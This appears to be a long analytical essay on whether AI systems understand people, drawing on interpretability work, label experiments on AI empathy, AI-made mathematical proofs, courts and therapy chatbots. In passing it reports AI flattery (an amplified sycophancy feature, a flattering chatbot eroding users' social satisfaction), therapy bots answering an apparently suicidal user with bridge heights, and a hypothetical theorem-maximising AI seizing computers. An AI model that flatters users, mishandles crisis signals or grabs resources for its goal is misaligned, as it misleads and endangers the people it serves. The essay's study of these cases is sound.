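Researchers also have some evidence about evaluative concepts. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when it read sycophantic praise. "Sycophantic" is a thick concept, because calling praise sycophantic both describes and condemns it. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model normally pointed out that the saying already existed. After the researchers strengthened the pattern, it congratulated the user on a brilliant insight. This shows that the model had a representation general enough to produce flattery about something new, but not that it represented flattery as bad, since a person can flatter skilfully without disapproving of flattery. To test whether the model represents the evaluation, researchers could look for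 something that its representations of sycophancy, cruelty and cowardice share, and see whether changing it alters the model's judgement of all three.

People do write anxiously about overdoses, so a believer in the capacity claim could say with some reason that the pattern for fear only reflects how people write about fear. Even then, the model has learned what makes an overdose frightening and can apply it to a number in a message, which is part of what believers in the claim think a machine can't do. These findings count against any version of the claim on which LLMs contain only associations between words. The view that understanding fear requires having been afraid is unaffected, because even a complete map of a model's activity might not show whether it feels anything.

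Nobody has such a map. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from the goal of fully explaining neural networks, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team would concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The same caution applies when using them to study what a model has grasped. If a translation indicated that a model saw the aunt's visit as an act of loyalty, researchers would still need to change the corresponding internal activity and check whether the model then explained her visit differently.

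## Experiments on people who are told that a machine responded to them

Even if a model saw the aunt's visit as an act of loyalty, her dying friend might still want another person to see it that way. According to the mutuality claim, some goods require being understood by a person, so we might expect a kind reply to do less for people who think a machine wrote it. Psychologists test this by giving people similar messages and telling some that a person wrote theirs and others that an AI did. If the messages are equally good, any difference in how the two groups feel that isn't due to chance must come from what they believe about the source.

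### Feeling heard

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both who wrote a reply and who participants were told had written it. Participants recorded a description of a difficult situation in their lives, and either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote a reply of similar length. The researchers told participants who had written the reply, truly or falsely, only when they came back to read it, so this information couldn't affect their descriptions. Participants rated how far the reply made them feel understood, validated and cared for, among other things, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score for feeling heard.

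The table gives average ratings out of 7 from 455 participants, calculated in cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, an online statistics course that uses the researchers' published data.

| Rating | Label: human | Label: AI | Real author: human | Real author: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.81 | 5.13 | 5.17 | 5.74 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.75 | 5.44 | 5.24 | 5.92 |
| "The responder understood me" | 5.80 | 5.09 | 5.07 | 5.79 |
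| Connection to the responder | 4.88 | 3.94 | 4.07 | 4.71 |

The AI label lowered the score for feeling heard by 0.68 points. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, gives an effect size (*d*) of 0.49. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human had replied would have felt more heard roughly 64% of the time.

But Bing Chat's replies also made people feel 0.57 points more heard than the human replies did, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people felt about equally heard by an AI they knew was an AI and a person they knew was a person. People felt most heard when they read an AI's words and thought a person had written them.

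Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues found a similar effect in nine studies with over 6,000 participants (*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 2025). In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute, and read a reply written by GPT-4. Those who thought another participant had written it found it more empathic (*d* = 0.34). They also reported more warmth, trust and shared energy between themselves and the responder (*d* = 0.43).

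Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study for a class, using a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 272 participants, the effects were 0.47 and 0.37. Both groups rated the replies highly, but people who thought they were hearing from an AI gave lower ratings.

These two studies controlled the content of the replies less strictly than Yin, Jia and Wakslak did. Participants were told who would reply before they described their experience, and the AI replied to whatever they wrote. If people say less when they expect a machine to reply, they may get a worse reply.

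People seem to tell a partner less when they think it is an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange answers to personal questions with a partner, such as what they valued most in a friendship. Students who thought their partner was an AI wrote about 182 words on average, compared with 198 for those who thought it was human. They also felt less close to the partner afterwards, at 3.72 instead of 4.17 on a nine-point scale, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students who wrote more tended to feel closer, so part of this difference may come from people putting less into a conversation with a machine. Closeness still grew during the conversation in both groups, by about 1.0 point among students who thought their partner was an AI and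 1.2 among those who thought it was human.

### Smaller and reversed effects

The label matters less to people judging a reply sent to someone else. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that these raters considered AI replies more compassionate than human ones, even when they knew which were which, and even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice to someone facing a break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, labelling the advice as AI-written had no statistically significant effect on ratings. But average ratings were lower under the AI label in all eight comparisons, and the researchers excluded another 288 people who couldn't remember their instructions correctly. They then repeated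 the experiment with 500 participants and a reminder of the label on every page. The AI label lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and of whether its author seemed to share the reader's feelings or situation (*d* = 0.21). The first experiment therefore seems to have missed a small effect.

Either way, these raters were not facing a break-up, and the advice was not about them. The mutuality claim concerns people who want someone to understand them, so it doesn't predict much about raters like these. Festor and colleagues themselves suggest that people in acute need of empathy, such as patients in palliative care, might be more reluctant to accept it from an AI.

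The label can also work in the AI's favour. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports an experiment in which 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a bookshop and listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude to them. They then wrote about it to what they believed was either a co-worker or an AI, and everyone heard the same recorded message of support. Those who attributed the message to an AI were less anxious afterwards (*d* = 0.57) and less worried about what the responder thought of them (*d* = 0.44). A second experiment with 1,099 people got similar results when the human was a stranger on a support line. In a third, people discussed real incidents with a real person or a real AI, and again worried less about the AI's opinion of them.

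This doesn't contradict the other findings, because Raveendhran and Foulk measured anxiety, stress and fear of judgement rather than feeling understood. They attribute their result to people expecting an AI to have little capacity for feeling, and so little motive to judge them. The same expectation could make a reply both less satisfying and less frightening. A person who understands someone can also think badly of him, so a man who envies his brother might reasonably prefer to tell a chatbot. Even if the mutuality claim is true, then, people will sometimes be better off without the good it describes.

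### Choosing who replies

Outside experiments, people usually choose whom to confide in. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, and always told them the truth about the source. In the first three studies, participants imagined a series of events, such as going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding he had died in his sleep. For each event, they picked a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI".

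Participants chose the human deck 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time in the three studies, but rated the AI's replies higher in all of them. The difference was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies and about 0.2 points in the third, where the human replies came from crisis responders and other people the researchers had selected for their skill. In a fourth study, 148 people chose who should respond to six experiences from their own lives. Wenger and colleagues draw the same general conclusion from all four studies.

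People can reasonably choose a reply they expect to like less, just as they keep a child's clumsy birthday card and throw away a better one from the bank. The participants' choices fit the idea that people want something from a person that good writing doesn't supply. But the preference for human replies was mild. In the first study, a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time, and nobody had to give anything up to hear from a person.

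Rubin and colleagues let participants choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants were willing to wait days or even weeks for the human. This suggests a stronger preference, perhaps because the experiences were their own. Festor and colleagues report that Rubin's participants thought replies with an AI label lacked shared feeling and concern. Wenger and colleagues also found that people chose humans more often if they thought the human replies showed more effort than the AI ones.

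### Does the effect wear off?

Many people now turn to AI for support anyway. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used it for emotional support or mental health advice. Festor and colleagues cite a figure of one third for the United Kingdom. These figures don't measure how many people feel understood by AI, since someone may talk to a chatbot at 2 a.m. because nobody else is awake.

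Longer studies suggest that people warm to AI as they use it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to an AI over five days. They came to see AI models as better advisers and reported slightly deeper and more intimate conversations over time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion and began talking to a new one. At first they confided much less deeply in the new one, but the gap shrank by more than 40% over four measurements.

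*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the most relevant study, assigned 1,364 people to an AI that flattered them, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood increased over three weeks of conversations about personal matters. People found the flattering AI more understanding, and those who talked to it became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral AI.

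None of these studies told some participants that they were talking to a person, so they don't show whether the label effect fades. People could grow fonder of a chatbot without the gap narrowing, since they might have grown even fonder of a supposed human. So far, the label experiments give little sign that the effect is fading. In late 2025, Zhao found an effect on perceived empathy at least as large as the one Rubin and colleagues had found with an older model, though Zhao's sample was small.

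In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner disclosing that a chatbot was an AI made no significant difference to what people thought of it (every *d* was below 0.08). This is weak evidence that people don't care whether they are talking to an AI, because the comparison group saw no label, rather than one saying "human", and most of them presumably already knew the chatbot was an AI.

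### Why the label matters

Zhao found that the AI label had only a small and statistically uncertain effect on ratings of how well the responder had grasped people's feelings. It had larger effects on ratings of whether the responder shared those feelings and cared about them. Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their other studies. So people who rate an AI's reply lower are mostly not doing so because they think a machine can't understand them. They seem to accept that it has followed what they said.

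Yin, Jia and Wakslak's results appear to conflict with this, since their AI label lowered agreement that the responder "understood me" by 0.71 points, but it lowered ratings of the reply's accuracy by only 0.32. Many participants may have thought that the AI got their situation right but still denied that it understood them, because they took "understood" to mean something closer to what Bailey calls humane understanding, which requires feeling. An experimenter could check this by asking people to explain their ratings, or by having the supposed AI and the supposed human make the same mistake about the story.

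To find out whether people miss care when they are told a machine responded, researchers need to vary care separately from the AI or human label. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) mentions an experiment that led people to believe an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. A fuller version would do the same with a human responder. If people felt no more heard by a bored stranger filling a quota than by an AI, but much more heard by a volunteer who had asked to reply, then care would explain most of the label's effect.

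Another explanation is that a person gives something up to empathize, while a chatbot doesn't. In the Association for Psychological Science's article, the psychologist Desmond Ong points out that human empathy builds a relationship one can rely on later, and the article adds that a friend who listens is choosing to give up time and energy. Wenger and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. They may have been judging effort from the text itself, since a long, careful message looks like hard work whoever wrote it. But perceived effort was also more strongly associated with feeling heard when the reply came from a person, which fits the idea that effort means more from someone who could have spent it elsewhere. Researchers could test this by telling some people that a stranger spent half an hour on a reply, and others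 that she wrote the same reply in a minute.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, labelled the same medical advice as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with an AI's help. People found the human advice more empathic than the AI advice (*d* = 0.27), but rated the joint advice no higher than the AI's. If the problem were only that machines can't understand or care, adding a human who can do both should have helped. Perhaps people assumed that the human had left the work to the AI. Rubin and colleagues found that people thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected that an AI had edited it, although Zhao's smaller study did not clearly confirm this. Suspicion is weaker evidence than a label, because people who disliked a reply for other reasons may have blamed an AI for it afterwards.

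The joint label's failure is also consistent with the last explanation, prejudice against anything an AI helped produce. People in the same study rated the advice as less reliable when told an AI had been involved, and reliability has little to do with feeling or caring. But they rated it just as easy to understand, so they didn't mark it down on everything. A low rating also need not reflect prejudice. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations to the person seeking advice, so someone who thinks that a chatbot has never been through a break-up *should* give it a lower score.

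If the effect is mainly prejudice, it should shrink as people get used to AI, and shrink most for qualities that an AI plainly has, such as accuracy. If it reflects a considered wish for a person's attention, it should survive in people who use chatbots every day and think highly of them. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to assign human and AI labels at random and keep the same people in the experiment for months, deceiving some of them about whom they were confiding in. An ethics board might not allow that.

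### Feeling understood and being understood

No version of this experiment could show whether the machine understands. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's study, the AI label lowered a reply's ratings by about the same amount whether a person or Bing Chat had written it. The people who wrote replies had read the descriptions they were responding to, and many had presumably understood them. If lower ratings were evidence that Bing Chat didn't understand the descriptions, they would be equally good evidence that these people didn't understand them either.

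High ratings are also poor evidence that someone has been understood. Kleinert and colleagues collected all the partners' answers before the experiment began, so whoever wrote them had never read what the students wrote. The students, who believed they were having a live conversation, still came to feel closer to their partner. If being understood by another person is a good, the students did not have it, even though they felt closer.

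Bing Chat did receive a description of each person's situation, but its replies were often formulaic. Eight of the first ten replies that cjleelab prints open with some version of "That sounds like a very difficult situation". The recipients included someone deciding whether to repair a truck and someone whose partner had been hit by a car. The second person knew the reply came from an AI and still gave it full marks for feeling heard. The reply may have been what that person needed, but it is hardly proof that Bing Chat deeply understood their life. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) makes the same two observations in its title.

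Even if the label effect disappeared, the mutuality claim could still be true. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy may be valuable to a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. People can also be wrong about what is good for them, so a lasting preference for human replies wouldn't prove the claim either. The experiments support a weaker version, that many people get more from a reply when they believe a person meant it. The size of the effect, up to about half a standard deviation, is probably a poor guide to how much this matters between friends, because most of the responders were strangers the participants would never hear from again.

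In a closer test, researchers would ask people to reread a comforting letter from an old friend, then tell them that a chatbot had written it. Many would probably be upset, but some of that would be anger at the friend for pretending. In a better version, the friend would say from the start that a chatbot wrote the letter, and the researchers would compare people's reactions to it with their reactions to a letter the friend had struggled to write alone.

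## What AI's work in mathematics, courts and care shows

A person who receives a comforting letter may care more about who wrote it than about any explanation it contains. In other practices, people need the explanation itself. Mathematicians build on one another's arguments, and a defendant needs to know why she lost to decide whether to appeal. AI now does serious work in mathematics and has begun to appear in judges' opinions. It also treats patients, who may not want reasons if they get better.

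### What mathematicians want from a proof

The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do that. One of his examples was the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand configurations. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof, though Thurston thought few of them doubted the theorem. They wanted to understand why it was true, and the computer's output didn't help them do that.

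He had seen something similar early in his own career. He proved so many theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) that other people began to leave the field. His papers were hard to build on because they assumed background that hardly anyone had. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time giving others the tools to join in.

Terence Tao took a related view in his 2007 essay *What Is Good Mathematics?* He listed many qualities that good mathematics can have, such as elegance, rigour, depth and usefulness, and observed that work with one of them tends to lead to work with the others. His main example was Szemerédi's theorem, which concerns evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23. The theorem has several very different proofs, each useful to people in other fields. Tao and Ben Green drew on them to show that the prime numbers contain evenly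 spaced sequences of any length. By this standard, a theorem's value depends partly on what people can do with its proof.

### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, amounts to a claim about how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*, and if the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √*x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000.

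Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. He didn't publish a paper with it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. The communities said they looked forward to work that would help explain the new ideas.

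Mathematicians have barely begun to understand the Riemann proof. Alpöge sketched his strategy in a short note, but experts could make no sense of it. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people will need years to distil the ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, with a readable proof about the equations of an ideal fluid first, a rougher one about ordinary fluids second, and the Riemann proof last. He did see an advantage in the Riemann proof having a human author whom mathematicians could talk to.

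### What a correct proof is good for

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from intelligible proofs, which convey ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could have written a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) likewise separate a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, its fitness for everything else proofs do in mathematics. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, contrasts "official" mathematics, the deduction of theorems from axioms, with the "secret" mathematics of how people manage to think about it.

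De Toffoli and Duede conclude that an AI that supplies only a logical proof has given an answer but not really solved the problem. They were writing about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, two months before the Riemann proof. Their conclusion seems too strict. Many results in number theory begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a reader who trusts the checkers can now drop that condition. Mathematicians also rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never read. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up more than ten thousand pages, and very few people know how it all fits together. But each of those pages had an author who could explain it, while so far nobody can explain most of Alpöge's code.

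Certainty is therefore valuable, and an unexplained proof provides it, but in this case it may have added less than one would expect. In October OpenAI had announced an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros lie within a fixed distance of the line where Riemann expected them. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that, in a sense, the vast majority of the consequences of Riemann's hypothesis already follow from the weaker one (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). If he is right, much of what mathematicians still wanted from a proof of the full hypothesis was an explanation.

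An unexplained answer can even do some harm. In September, before anyone had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) warned that one produced mainly by AI could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. He thought the problem mattered mostly for what people would invent while trying to solve it, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how far they can trust their simulations. Once a solution exists, fewer people will try. Thurston's work on foliations, done without a computer, had roughly this effect on that field.

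Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, makes the same complaint about manners. She holds that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it and to say which steps are new, and she accuses OpenAI of neglecting this duty when it released 372 results across 719 files. She thinks the company behaved like a careless human mathematician, and that a journal should respond as it would to one, by sending the paper back.

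### AI proofs that people can follow

AI proofs aren't inherently unreadable. Experts have explained the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, described it to Quanta Magazine as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. The proof required connections that people had missed, but no new concepts.

Google DeepMind's two papers of December 2026 also contain arguments written for people to read. They concern number systems in which factorisation can fail to be unique. Among whole numbers, 6 factorises into primes only as 2 × 3. If we add √−5 to the system, 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. A finite object called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in each system. The number of its elements that give the identity when raised to the fifth power is always 1, 5, 25 or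 another power of 5. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted, among other things, that this number averages exactly 2 over all the systems made by adding the square root of a negative number. The average would be 2 if, for example, a quarter of the systems had five such elements and the rest had one, since ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2.

According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), mathematicians had settled the corresponding question about cubes in 1971, but for fifth powers they could not show that the average was finite. DeepMind's agents, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved that the average is 2. The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. The main paper is 191 pages long and its companion 70, and a computer has checked the main theorems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that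 DeepMind withheld the Lean code at first, so number theorists had only the written argument. Alpöge had given them code without an argument.

A Lean proof may not be a good reason to trust the written proof released with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

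In these results people can't follow the machine, which is the reverse of the situation the capacity claim describes. But they also offer some evidence about what machines can follow. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Finding a gap in a long argument requires seeing what each step is supposed to establish, which is a large part of following mathematical reasons.

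It is harder to say whether models grasp why a theorem is worth proving. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the work for months. Avigad (2026) gives the example in *The Future of Mathematics* of the lecture in which Riemann introduced a new way of thinking about curved spaces. The lecture contained hardly any theorems and its benefits took decades to appear, so no training method that rewards success on set problems could have detected its value. This is good reason to doubt that such training teaches a model which ideas will matter. But models also learn from mathematicians' writing, which is full of opinions about which ideas matter, and on TasteVal a model chose experiments in AI research more efficiently than experts did.

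The participation claim fits mathematics better. David Holmes, who co-wrote a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has always combined several roles. An author had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it, and would be embarrassed if someone found a mistake. He said an LLM cannot fill all of these roles. Claude can answer questions about a proof, but it is doubtful that it can be embarrassed. The preprint server Hexagon now requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of the AI's text they understand.

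### Reasons owed to the person judged

Mathematicians may have to wait years for an explanation of the Riemann proof, and Huiberts would say they are owed one. But a court that imprisoned a man and promised to explain later would wrong him much more seriously, even if the sentence was correct.

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a chance at a job with the Red Cross because a data broker had confused her with someone facing a drugs charge. She could correct the mistake only because she found out what the broker's report said. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a right to explanations from institutions with this much power over them, because they need to be able to speak up for themselves. An explanation helps them plan what to do differently next time and hold the institution to account for mistakes and unfair rules. They therefore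 need to know both how the rules led to the decision and what is supposed to justify the rules.

Vredenburgh's argument concerns what the person receives, so a machine could in principle satisfy it by giving true and usable reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in February 2025. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Seventeen million lines of Lean would not meet this standard either, although they record the reasoning perfectly.

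In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), John Tasioulas criticises judging AI only by how good its outcomes are. He thinks the procedures by which people reach decisions, and taking part in them, also matter. He thinks that even if a machine's sentences were as just as a judge's, a defendant would lose something valuable if no fellow human being had made the decision and could take responsibility for it. This is an argument for the mutuality claim, or something close to it, that applies even if the machine reasons well.

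The argument is most convincing in criminal cases. A judge who sentences a woman for theft also condemns the theft on behalf of her community, and it is unclear what a machine's condemnation would mean. Someone disputing a parking fine may care only that the decision is correct and quick. People facing a two-year wait for a benefits hearing might reasonably prefer a prompt decision from a good machine, provided they could still appeal to a person.

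### Asking a model what a word means

Judges have mostly used LLMs for more modest tasks. In 2024 the US appeals court judge Kevin Newsom had to consider whether installing a trampoline level with the ground in a client's garden counted as "landscaping". The installer's insurance covered landscaping, and a child had been hurt on the trampoline. Dictionaries didn't settle the question, so Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and got the answer from both that it could count as landscaping. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that LLMs might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words, because they are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing.

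A few months later Newsom tried again, in the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier but had not touched him. Sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked three models, ten times each, what this phrase ordinarily means. The 30 answers differed in length and wording but agreed on the main idea, and he thought the small differences resembled those among people's answers.

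But repeating the same question is a weak test of stability. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether various events fell under the terms of insurance policies, and varied the form of the question. The same model could reach very different conclusions depending on the form, and the models' answers agreed only weakly or moderately with people's. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked leading models which party should win in 500 hard disputes from real cases. Even when they repeated an identical question, with settings meant to remove randomness, the models sometimes switched sides.

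These researchers tested models that are now well behind the best ones, and judges also disagree about hard cases. But unstable answers matter more in court than in most other places. If the answer depends on whether a clerk writes "Is this landscaping?" or "Would you call this landscaping?", the losing party can fairly say that the wording of a prompt decided the case, and nobody could offer her that as a reason for losing. A survey of ordinary speakers could have the same fault, but everyone could at least inspect the questions and the spread of replies.

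Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy had influenced the judges more than precedent had. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, even when Posner and Saran tried to change this with prompts. Judges are supposed to follow the law, and they justify their decisions by citing it, so the model's verdicts fitted the official reasons better than the judges' own did. One could still take the result as evidence that the model missed something human, especially if sympathy is sometimes a way of noticing an injustice.

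Court rules so far leave decisions to people. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns judges against delegating decisions to AI. California requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on confidentiality and checking the AI's output. In England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. The European Union's AI Act treats AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk and requires people to make the final decision. Judges can easily break such rules without noticing. In October 2025, two US federal judges admitted that orders they had withdrawn contained errors because their staff had used AI. The judges had signed reasons that nobody had properly thought through, and the failure was theirs because their authority gave the orders force.

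### Patients and their chatbots

Patients may have less need for reasons. In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. The table shows the average change in symptoms. The three questionnaires use different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

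| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating disorders | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

The effect sizes ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9, which is large for this kind of treatment. Participants spent an average of more than six hours with Therabot and rated their relationship with it about as highly as outpatients in earlier research had rated theirs with human therapists. On the usual questionnaire for this, patients report whether they agree with the therapist on goals and whether they believe the therapist likes and appreciates them. An AI can share a patient's goal in the sense of working towards it. If Therabot feels nothing, patients who thought it liked them were mistaken, but they still seem to have got better.

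Comparison with a waiting list makes any treatment look more effective, because people on the list receive no attention and know it. The researchers also monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times because they were worried about a participant's safety, and another 13 times to correct something inappropriate it had written.

Chatbots have compared less favourably with more demanding alternatives. In a 2025 trial with 104 Ukrainian women who had anxiety disorders and lived in war zones, Liana Spytska compared a chatbot with three hours of psychotherapy a week. Anxiety fell by 30–35% among women who used the chatbot and by 45–50% among those who saw a therapist. Jessica McFadyen and colleagues gave 540 people either a generative AI program for cognitive behavioural therapy or digital workbooks. People used the AI more often and for longer, but overall both groups' symptoms improved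 by about the same amount. A chatbot available at any hour may still help many people who would otherwise get nothing.

In the same year Jared Moore and colleagues found serious failures when they tested models and commercial therapy bots against standards drawn from ten guides for therapists. When a user wrote that he had just lost his job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, one bot gave him the height of the Brooklyn Bridge. In another test, the user believed he was already dead, and models often failed to respond in a way that would help him see otherwise. The models answered appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for licensed therapists. They also expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression.

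The bot that answered the question about bridges had the relevant facts but missed their significance, as Dreyfus predicted. Many other models detected the danger, so this failure isn't a fixed limit. Moore and colleagues also raise an objection that better models wouldn't remove, which is that a bond between therapist and patient requires the therapist to have an identity and something at stake. If they mean that patients can't form a useful bond without these, Therabot's ratings count against them. They may be right if they mean that such a bond is incomplete, but a depressed man who sleeps again after four weeks has received most of what he came for. He could also get relief from depression in other ways, such as medication, whereas the point of visiting a dying person is the company itself, and a symptom score doesn't measure whether that person had it.

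### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In each of these practices, one can pursue a result while neglecting the practice itself. A company can maximise theorems, a court can maximise cases closed, and a therapy app can maximise hours of use. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay by Peli Grietzer, argues that giving an AI such a goal is itself a mistake. Grietzer holds that rational people mostly act as a practice requires, not for the sake of final goals. The essay's formula for this is "promote *x* *x*-ingly", as when a mathematician promotes mathematics mathematically or a kind person promotes kindness kindly.

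Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. In the practices he has in mind, actions that score highly by the standards reliably, though not always, cause more high-scoring actions later. For example, a clear proof teaches its readers a method, which some of them use to prove something else clearly, and everyone gets better at recognising clarity in the process. An honest talk between friends makes the next one easier. Grietzer compares this to health. A healthy tiger tends to still be healthy five minutes later because its body maintains itself, and this tendency is part, but not all, of what we mean by health.

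Tao's essay on good mathematics is Grietzer's main example. Grietzer argues that if a broad mathematical vision keeps producing theorems, elegance and clarity, that is evidence that the vision is good in its own right and that mathematicians have identified something real. Someone who thinks in terms of goals might instead read Tao as saying that we value theorems, elegance and clarity for themselves, and the vision only because it produces them. We could apply Grietzer's reasoning to friendship too. The discovery that people with close friends live longer should not persuade anyone that friendship is just a way to live longer.

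Grietzer thinks AI trained to act this way would also be safer. An AI built to produce as many theorems as possible might have reason to take over the planet for its computing power. An AI that followed a mathematician's standards would have no such reason, because seizing computers isn't mathematics. He admits this boundary is less clear than it sounds, since mathematicians also apply for grants and buy computers. He therefore proposes "support practices" with their own standards, such as couples therapy, in which a good therapist serves a relationship without being part of it.

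The Riemann proof has established a very strong theorem, but it will be good mathematics in Grietzer's and Tao's sense only if people or other models learn to use it.

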